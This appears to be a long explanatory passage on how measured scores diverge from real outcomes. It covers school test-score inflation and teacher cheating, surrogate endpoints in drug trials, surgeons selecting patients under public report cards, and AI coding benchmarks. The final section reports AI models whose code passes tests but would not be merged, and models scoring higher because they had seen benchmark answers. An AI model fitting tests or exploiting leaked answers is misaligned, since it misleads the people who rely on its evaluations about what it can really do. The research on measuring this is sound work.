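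Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for the low-stakes test. Suppose scores on the high-stakes test rise by 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 69th percentile, while scores on a low-stakes test of the same subject rise by 0.1. Most of the gain has not carried over to the low-stakes test. Researchers use the term *score inflation* for any part of a rise in scores that doesn't reflect a rise in knowledge. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, but this barely affects the comparison if they try equally hard every year. A difference in content between the tests is a more serious problem, because pupils may have learned things that only the high-stakes test covers.

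### Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools for their results on a state test called KIRIS. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers stood to earn millions of dollars in bonuses and that schools that fell short could face outside intervention. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron checked the KIRIS gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, made the same comparison for Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test to finish high school. The table shows the gains in standard deviations, with a range for Texas because results differed between ethnic groups.

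| Subject and years | State test | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Kentucky, fourth-grade maths, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Kentucky, eighth-grade maths, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Texas, fourth-grade reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

KIRIS was an expensive test that included written answers and practical tasks. The Hoover Institution cites an estimate that it cost between $120 million and $254 million in the 1995–96 school year, but its scores were still inflated. Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

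Some of the score gains in Texas reflected real learning. The state's fourth-graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP maths between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than pupils nationally, although gains on the state test were even larger. In fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade maths, Texas did little or no better than the rest of the country.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* rejects the usual explanation that high stakes inflate scores, and blames lax test security whatever the stakes. The Texas case can't settle the question because the state's test was only partly secure. Texas published its questions after each test and set new ones the next year, so pupils couldn't simply memorise old answers. But the format and content changed little, and teachers gave the test to their own classes. The two explanations are also compatible, since a teacher needs both a reason to cheat and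 an opportunity.

Gaps between state tests and NAEP have since been smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year changes from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic, and found that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. In Kentucky's fourth-grade maths, the gap had been about 0.22 every two years. But a small gap can still reverse the direction of a trend. From 2015 onwards, state scores rose by an average of 0.03 every two years, while NAEP scores fell by 0.02. The researchers don't treat the whole gap as inflation, because state tests follow state curricula more closely than NAEP does.

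Large gains on high-stakes tests are therefore a poor measure of how much accountability improves learning. *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (Hout and Elliott, eds., 2011) is a National Academies review of the evidence. According to Education Week (2011), it estimated that school-level schemes like the federal No Child Left Behind law produced an average gain of about 0.08 standard deviations on outside tests such as NAEP.

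### What teachers did

The simplest response to pressure is to change the pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used two clues to look for this in Chicago's elementary schools. When a teacher alters answer sheets, the class's scores tend to jump and then drop back the following year. The sheets may also contain suspicious patterns, such as the same string of answers from many pupils, or correct answers to hard questions from pupils who missed easy ones. They estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how many cheated.

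Chicago then checked the method in spring 2002 by retesting more than 100 classrooms under close supervision, as Jacob and Levitt (2002) describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers*. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the method had flagged, but hardly at all in randomly chosen classrooms or in those whose large gains had looked honest.

A cheating rate of 4–5% barely affects a city's average, but it could ruin a prize for the best teachers. If the city rewarded the 5% of classrooms with the largest gains, many of the winners could be cheats, just as the rare candidates with a 20-point bug won in the earlier example.

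Teachers can also raise a school's rating without breaking the rules, by choosing which pupils to help. Under No Child Left Behind, a school's rating depended on how many pupils reached a pass mark. If the pass mark is 50, raising a pupil from 48 to 51 adds a pass, but raising one from 20 to 40 does not. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, tested whether this incentive affected results in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, just after the law came in, with fifth-graders who had taken it in 2001 and had similar scores in third grade.

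Pupils in the middle of the range did better in both reading and maths in 2002. Those in roughly the lowest fifth did not, and the evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. A similar pattern followed a 1996 city reform with its own pass mark. These results come from high-stakes tests, so some of the improvement in the middle may be score inflation. Even inflated gains would mean that teachers had concentrated on pupils near the pass mark.

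A score can also mislead when nobody has changed their behaviour to raise it. The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone on a course the same exam, and requires students to take later courses that build on the first. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records to follow more than 10,000 students from one course to the next. In maths, professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to have students who did significantly worse in later maths, science and engineering courses. Students of more experienced professors tended to do worse in the introductory course but better in the later ones.

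Student ratings predicted results in the current course but were a poor guide to later ones. An academy could therefore learn little from ratings about which professors prepared students best, and if it promoted professors on introductory results, it would tend to choose the wrong people. The differences are modest, since a professor one standard deviation better than average raised introductory results by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The study can't show what the professors did differently, but some may have kept closely to the exam while others taught more of the underlying ideas.

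### Pupils as adults

Other evidence suggests that test scores do capture something lasting. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked the school records of more than a million children to tax records. They predicted each pupil's test score from earlier scores and other characteristics. A teacher's *value-added* is how far the pupils' actual scores exceed their predicted scores, on average. For each class, they estimated the teacher's value-added from classes in other years, so that chance differences in one class would not affect both the estimate and the outcomes compared with it.

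Pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to go to college, earned more as adults and were less likely to have children as teenagers. In *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, an earlier version of the work, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2011) estimated that having a teacher one standard deviation better for a single year raised earnings at age 28 by about 1%. Replacing a teacher from the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a whole class's lifetime income by more than $250,000.

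The main dispute is about whether good teachers caused these differences or were assigned pupils who would have done well anyway. Chetty and colleagues had tested this by looking at staff changes, and found that when a teacher with high value-added joined a grade, that grade's scores rose by about as much as predicted. The economist Jesse Rothstein repeated the test with data from North Carolina. He found that when such teachers arrived, their pupils also tended to have better scores from the previous grade, before the new teacher could have had any effect. This suggested that the intake had changed too. Chetty and colleagues replied that the link was largely mechanical, because some of the same past test results went into both the value-added estimates and the earlier scores. They also responded to the American Statistical Association, which had warned that value-added scores typically measure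 correlation, not causation.

Even if Chetty and colleagues are right that value-added predicted earnings in the past, it might stop doing so once teachers' jobs depend on it. The scores in their data mostly had little influence on how schools judged individual teachers, and the researchers acknowledge that higher stakes could lead to cheating and teaching to the test. Their main analysis of adult outcomes leaves out the top 1% of teachers by value-added, who would get the largest bonuses if pay depended on the measure, because their results looked suspiciously like test manipulation.

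Pupils can still benefit later in life when the stakes are high. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) studied Texas high schools in the 1990s, when the state rated each school mainly by its pass rates. Schools in danger of a "Low Performing" rating raised their pupils' scores on the high-stakes exams. These pupils were later more likely to complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25.

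Schools trying to move up to a better rating produced no overall benefit, and their lowest-scoring pupils ended up with less education and much lower earnings. These schools seem to have responded by placing more low scorers in special education, which kept them out of the pass rate. A school just short of a higher rating could reach it by exempting a few pupils this way. A school at risk of the lowest rating usually had too many failing pupils to avoid that rating through exemptions, so it had to teach them. The state used the same test in both cases, but the rating rules gave the schools different incentives.

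Texas also had large inflated gains on its state tests in that decade, so inflation and real benefits can occur together. An overseer who finds that most of a rise in scores is inflated still has to ask whether the rest is worth having, and which pupils were worse off as a result.

### A test without consequences

Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, explains why a test that tracks progress well is often a bad basis for teachers' pay. If every question is new each year, nobody can tell whether lower scores mean weaker pupils or a harder test. Test developers therefore reuse some questions, often 20% or more of the previous year's, or try questions out on pupils beforehand. They also favour formats that have worked well in the past. These practices make scores comparable from year to year when stakes are low, but they give teachers a reason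 to drill pupils on old papers when stakes are high.

Neal proposes two separate tests, one to track what pupils know and another to judge teachers. NAEP already does the first job. In each state it typically tests about 1,750 pupils from 100 schools in a given subject and grade, usually every two years. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more than one pupil has time for. No pupil or school receives a score, so teachers gain almost nothing from coaching. AI developers apply the same principle when they hold a signal out of training. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because poor results can still embarrass a state's leaders.

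NAEP's protection against gaming has a drawback, since parents and officials can't use it to judge a particular school. Its results are noisy even for whole states, and reardon and colleagues estimate that less than half of the variation between states in measured two-year changes reflects real differences. State tests have much less sampling error because almost every pupil takes them, but changes in their scores are biased upwards and partly reflect things that NAEP doesn't measure.

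NAEP and state tests are more useful together. For 2015 to 2024, again without the pandemic, the typical error in estimating a state's true two-year change on the NAEP scale was 0.047 standard deviations using NAEP alone and 0.087 using the raw change on the state test. The researchers then corrected the state-test figure for its average bias and counted only about a quarter of the amount by which a state differed from the average. This reduced the error to 0.033, lower than with NAEP alone, and using both tests reduced it to 0.027. But the correction depends on past NAEP results and could become inaccurate if states changed their tests or raised the stakes.

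In April 2025 the National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB) cut NAEP's twelfth-grade history and science tests through 2032 and cancelled state-level results for twelfth-grade reading and maths, but kept the legally required reading and maths tests in grades 4 and 8 (Education Week, 2025). In May 2026 it restored some of the dropped tests and offered states more results of their own, including in eighth-grade science and civics. States that opt in need a larger sample of pupils but pay nothing extra. Schools took the latest reading and maths tests between January and March 2026, and the Texas Education Agency's *National Assessment of Educational Progress* page gives 2027 as the expected date for results. A state that changed its teaching in the autumn of 2025 will therefore wait more than a year for its first NAEP results.

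### Paying teachers by rank

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) proposes a way to judge teachers that doesn't need comparable scores. Officials group pupils from many schools who had similar results the year before. At the end of the year, all the pupils sit a completely new test and are ranked within their group. In a group of ten, a pupil who beats six of the other nine scores 6/9, or 0.67. The teacher's bonus depends on the class average of these figures.

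Only the order of pupils within a group counts, so it doesn't matter whether this year's test is harder than last year's. The developers don't have to repeat questions, so drilling pupils on old papers is much less useful. There is also no pass mark, and moving a weak pupil past one rival in a group of ten counts as much as moving a strong pupil past one rival in another group of ten. Barlevy and Neal prove that, under certain conditions, the scheme leads teachers to give every pupil the amount of effort that is best for society.

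Ranks can't show whether pupils in general are learning more, because ranks and bonuses stay the same if every teacher improves equally. Officials still need a test like NAEP to follow the overall trend. Neal adds that both the questions and their formats must be hard to predict, which would probably make scores too unreliable, by normal testing standards, to track achievement. The scheme also doesn't stop teachers from altering answer sheets, and teachers who compete with close colleagues have less reason to help them.

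Randomised trials in China had encouraging results. *Pay by Design* assigned teachers in 216 schools to three kinds of performance pay. Payment by rank raised achievement more than bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain, and it helped pupils of all levels. In *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China*, a version of payment by rank with larger rewards for helping weaker pupils raised average achievement by 0.10 standard deviations and that of low achievers by 0.15. In Tanzania, however, a simpler scheme with several pass marks raised scores at least as much as payment by rank. All of these trials measured success by test scores, and the pupils are only now becoming old enough for researchers to compare their earnings.

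## Medicine: surrogate measures and patient outcomes

A new treatment's effect on patients often takes as long to measure as pupils' earnings. Patients want to live longer or feel better, and a *clinical endpoint* measures this directly by recording how a patient feels, functions or survives. A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier measure, such as a blood test or a scan, that stands in for the clinical endpoint. Doctors use cholesterol, for example, as a surrogate for the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

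Surrogates shorten trials. Among women treated after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, it took about 156 months for 20% to die, but only about 72 months for 20% to die or have the cancer return (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*).

Surrogates can also make trials much smaller. Suppose a cancer drug cuts deaths in the first year from 10% to 8% and raises the share of patients whose tumours shrink from 20% to 40%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients per group to detect the difference in deaths, but only about 80 per group to detect the difference in tumour shrinkage, by the formula used earlier to compare two coding models. The smaller trial is a worthwhile substitute only if the drug's effect on tumours is a good predictor of its effect on deaths.

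### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that come too early, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors reasoned that drugs which suppressed these beats should save lives. Hundreds of thousands of patients a year took them for this purpose, which regulators had not approved, according to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*

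The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test this reasoning. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six early beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 (75%) responded with fewer early beats (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only these patients, in whom the surrogate had already improved, went on to the main trial, where researchers randomly gave each of them either the drug that had worked or a placebo.

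In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) summarises the final death count, after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
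| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about five extra deaths per 100 patients. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a follow-on trial of moricizine also ended early because patients had too many cardiac deaths in their first two weeks on the drug and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

### How fewer early beats can go with more deaths

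Doctors had assumed that the drugs affected survival only by suppressing early beats. A causal diagram shows what this left out.

```
             damage to the heart
                |            |
                v            v
  drug ---> early beats --?--> death
    |                          ^
    |                          |
    +----- other effects ------+
```

A damaged heart produces early beats and is also more likely to fail, so early beats would be a good predictor of death even if they did no harm. In that case, suppressing them would not prevent deaths. Worse, a drug can suppress the beats and damage the heart in some other way.

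The trial measured only the combined effect of these paths. If suppressing the beats saved one patient in 100, the drugs' other effects must have killed about six in 100. Exactly how the drugs caused these deaths is still uncertain. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that patients on the drugs had arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart about as often as patients on placebo, but were more likely to die from them.

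A surrogate can also make a good drug look weak. Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer, can have important effects on tumours long after the first scans. DeMets and colleagues cite a review of 24 trials in which the drugs' effects on tumour shrinkage correlated only moderately (0.57) with their effects on survival.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a surrogate in 1989. A test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. The central condition is

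*P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*).

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result (*S*), knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve the prediction of the outcome (*T*). The surrogate must also give some information about the outcome, so *P*(*T* | *S*) must differ from *P*(*T*). Early heartbeats fail the first condition. If the drugs had affected survival only by reducing early heartbeats, patients with fewer of them should have died less often, but they did not.

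The condition guarantees that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. It doesn't guarantee that a treatment that changes the surrogate also changes the outcome, as *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out, although many people believe it does. Suppose the yearly risk of death is 5% for people with normal blood pressure and 10% for people whose blood pressure is too high or too low, whatever drugs they take. A new drug moves one patient in ten from high to normal, and another one in ten from normal to low. Average blood pressure falls, but the death rate stays the same.

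The criterion is also very strict, because a surrogate fails it if the treatment has even a single side effect that changes survival. Buyse (2011) suggests in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* that the criterion may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding any good surrogate.

### Comparing effects across trials

A less demanding test ignores the mechanism and asks whether the surrogate has predicted well in the past. Researchers collect several randomised trials and estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome in each. They then calculate *R*², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain. (Economists have a related method, the surrogate index, which combines several early measures to predict a later one.)

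A measure can correlate with outcomes among patients and still fail to predict how much a treatment helps them. Some women with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, and the tissue removed then shows whether any cancer is left. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 such trials with 11,955 patients. Women with no cancer left relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. Across trials, however, a treatment's effect on the share of women with no remaining cancer was almost useless for predicting its effect on their later health (*R*² = 0.03).

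Differences between patients can produce this pattern. For example, half the patients might have mild disease, with 60% responding to treatment and 90% surviving five years. The other half might have severe disease, with 20% responding and 50% surviving. If response has no effect on survival, 80% of responders will survive, compared with 63% of non-responders, because most responders had mild disease. A new drug could raise both response rates by 20 percentage points and leave overall survival at 70%.

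Doctors can also weaken a surrogate by acting on it. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to women who still have cancer, those women may survive as long as the others. A drug that leaves fewer women with remaining cancer may then have no survival advantage, even if the surrogate was originally perfect.

Other surrogates predict survival much better. In the HER2-positive cancers mentioned above, the *R*² between treatment effects on recurrence or death and effects on death alone was 0.85 across eight trials with 21,480 patients. But a surrogate can become less reliable over time. In advanced bowel cancer, effects on the time until the disease worsened predicted effects on survival with an *R*² of 0.98 across ten trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the *R*² fell because patients by then had more treatments available after their disease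 worsened.

### Cancer drugs approved early

In 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval, a faster route that lets it approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that moved from accelerated to regular approval. The trials supporting accelerated approval had a median of only 143 patients, and 84% of the trials relied mainly on how many patients' cancers responded.

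Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%) and neither benefit for 19. The other seven had no result yet. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA had moved 29 of the 46 to regular approval, including nine for which trials had shown neither benefit.

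A more recent cohort study, *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025), found that 25 of 77 confirmatory trials (32%) had shown longer survival by the time of regular approval. The other 52 had relied on surrogates, so the FDA had often checked one surrogate with another. Over a median of five more years, evidence of longer survival emerged for only seven of those 52. The study covers only drugs that reached regular approval, so it leaves out the failures that companies withdrew.

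A drug may extend survival even if its trial shows no survival benefit. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, point out that patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which narrows any difference in survival between the groups. Some trials are also too small to detect a difference in deaths.

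Since Congress tightened the rules in late 2022, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it can withdraw failed drugs faster. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 counts a trial as under way if it has started to enrol patients, has a realistic completion date and is progressing towards it. The FDA "generally intends" to enforce this, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Describing When a Confirmatory Trial of a Drug* (2025), but it allows exceptions. In September 2025 it approved a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, although the company had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial.

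The agency has also become more willing to remove drugs. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 cancer drug approvals withdrawn since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021.

Starting confirmatory trials early seems to shorten the wait for regular approval. In the study of 102 uses, the median time to regular approval was 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the first approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Some of this gap may be because companies start trials sooner for drugs they have more faith in. Drugs that turned out to lengthen survival also got regular approval faster, so a long delay is a sign that a drug may not lengthen survival.

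### Patients who cannot wait

Accelerated approval brings useful drugs to patients about three years sooner. If half the people with a disease die each year, only one in eight of today's patients will be alive in three years, so waiting for certainty would deny the drug to most of them. Early approval gave people with HIV or chronic myeloid leukaemia access to drugs that transformed their treatment.

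Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated the policy's effect on patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of them received cancer drugs during the early-access period. Only 45% took a drug for a use that lengthened survival, and 17% took one for a use that the manufacturer or the FDA later withdrew. Even so, early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life by 2022, or about five months per patient. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain.

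A surrogate that is wrong more often than right can therefore still be worth acting on if a few successes are large enough. The average cost was about $263,000 per year of life gained, and for breast cancer it was $4.5 million. These figures may be too low, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assumed it was for one that lengthened survival.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports better outcomes in everyday practice for most of the early-approved drugs it covers. Three of the four researchers worked for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. Comparisons outside randomised trials can also be distorted by hidden differences between the groups, the same problem that misled Facebook's advertisers.

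Patients disagree about how much certainty to require before approval. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, some people with cancer said nobody should wait for complete certainty, while others wanted proof of longer survival or better quality of life even if it took more time.

The argument from urgency is weaker when evidence on the outcome already exists, because a surrogate is a reasonable substitute for missing evidence but a poor reason to set aside disappointing results. The FDA's advisers voted against regular approval for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because its trials had not shown convincingly that it helped patients. In 2021 the agency approved it by the accelerated route instead, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain.

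### When surgeons' death rates became public

Early heartbeats misled doctors about the drugs, which would have killed as many patients even if no one had been trying to achieve a good score. The remedy was to count deaths, but that is not enough when the people being judged can choose which patients' deaths are included.

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. Surgeons can hardly disguise a death, but they can lower their published rate by declining to operate on patients who seem likely to die.

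The states tried to prevent this with *risk adjustment*, which compares a surgeon's actual deaths with the number expected from the patients' ages, illnesses and other recorded details. Its accuracy is limited by the records. Suppose two patients have diabetes on file, and the formula gives each a 4% risk of death. The surgeon can see that one is fit, with a true risk of 2%, and the other is frail, with a true risk of 6%. By accepting only patients like the first, the surgeon would have half the expected number of deaths without operating any better.

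Even accurate risk adjustment leaves a lot to luck. An average surgeon who performs 100 operations, each with a 3% risk of death, will have three deaths on average but has about an 8% chance of six or more. A surgeon who fears a ruined reputation may avoid the riskiest patients to make a result like that less likely.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for the effects in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. If surgeons turn away sick patients, the people who have surgery are no longer comparable with those who had it before. The researchers therefore also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, because surgeons have little influence over who is in that group. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and used each patient's hospital spending in the previous year to measure how ill the patient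 had been.

Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among bypass patients relative to other states, so the policy looked successful when judged on this group alone. But the patients who had bypasses were also healthier than before, since their earlier hospital spending fell by 4–5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such fall in earlier spending.

After the states published the figures, bypass operations became more common among heart attack patients, but only among those who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients did not have more bypasses, and they had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from about 9%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. One version of the analysis found that their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage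 points, while another found no significant change.

One benefit of publication was that more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the policy harmed patients overall, at least in its first few years.

Earlier studies of New York credited the published figures with a dramatic improvement in care, but they counted only people who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues got a similar result when they did the same. Some of the improvement may still have been real, because poorly rated hospitals changed their practices and highly rated ones gained patients. Later work by Chen and Meinecke found both better care and selection of patients when results were public, according to a 2012 blog post by Healthcare Economist, *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores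 on Health Care Quality*. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which effect was larger. Weak surgeons might also improve or give up the operation over a longer period, which a study that ends in 1994 would miss.

Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, not just those who have an operation. A hospital that refuses surgery to a frail heart attack patient would still have that patient in its figures. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, and the researchers found no clear sign that hospitals there were selecting patients. Readmissions with heart failure fell by 0.6 points relative to states without published results, although California's figures could have affected only the last year of the data.

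This design gives up some detail. In 1994, only 16% of elderly heart attack patients had a bypass within a year, so a death rate for all of them would provide much less information about any one surgeon.

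## AI evaluation: automatic benchmarks, expert review and real work

A company that wants to know whether a new AI model does good work can run an automatic benchmark, ask experts to review the model's work, or give the model the kind of project that clients pay for. This choice is much like a drug regulator's choice between early measures and slower evidence. The table gives a rough comparison of the three options.

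| | Automatic benchmark | Expert review | Realistic paid project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one judgement | Computing time, once somebody has written the tests | An hour or two of skilled work | Hours of computing, then people to inspect the result |
| Delay | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Days, or months if the client's later experience counts |
| Main source of noise | Too few tasks | Reviewers who disagree | Few projects, all different |
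| Undeserved points come from | Fitting the tests or having seen the answers | Work that looks better than it is | Defects that appear only after delivery |

### Code that passes its tests

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review. Its August 2025 *Research Update* used 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's code changes and found that none could be merged into a project's official code without more work. The four that had passed every test still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average, a third of the time the original programmers typically took to do a whole task.

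In March 2026 METR published a larger study with outside judges. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR added 31 that had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they had done so in only one of the 27 problems involved.

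About half of the changes that passed would not have been merged, even after METR allowed for inconsistent reviewing. Some had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

To measure the inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

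Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. The acceptance rate for human work is imprecise because it is based on only 47 changes. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers reject good changes at random. They may have rejected some for other reasons, since they were judging old problems without their usual automatic checks. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so most of their objections to human work were fairly small. When METR applied this lower standard to the models' changes, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

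Expert review was therefore noisy, while the tests were distorted.

METR notes that the newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and that later models may do better. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise after reading the reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

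If developers were fitting their models to the tests, the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers should grow over time. Acceptance did improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence was weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

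To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Most often, the tests rejected correct code because they required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems still make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Even if all the others were sound, a model that relied on skill alone could expect to score little more than 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

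A model that had seen the answers could score higher, which is gaming even if nobody intended it. The problems came from public code, which developers also use as training data. OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

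OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 problems that an automatic filter had picked out, and they judged 249 broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken. The two methods differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1% for the agents. If the engineers were right, the cheaper agent review missed more than half of the flaws that make gaming easiest.

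### Putting a maintainer's judgement into the grader

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. It tests whether a maintainer would merge the model's code, which is also what METR asked its reviewers. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for it and spent over 40 hours on each.

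The maintainers write down their standards as a rubric, which tests and a language model apply to the models' answers without the maintainers having to read them. Some criteria are essential, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Building the benchmark this way took about 6,000 hours of expert work, but grading each new model takes only computing time.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It did this with the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the screen's error output. The result looks the same to a user, so the solution would pass ordinary tests. It fails the rubric because the message would split in two if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings.

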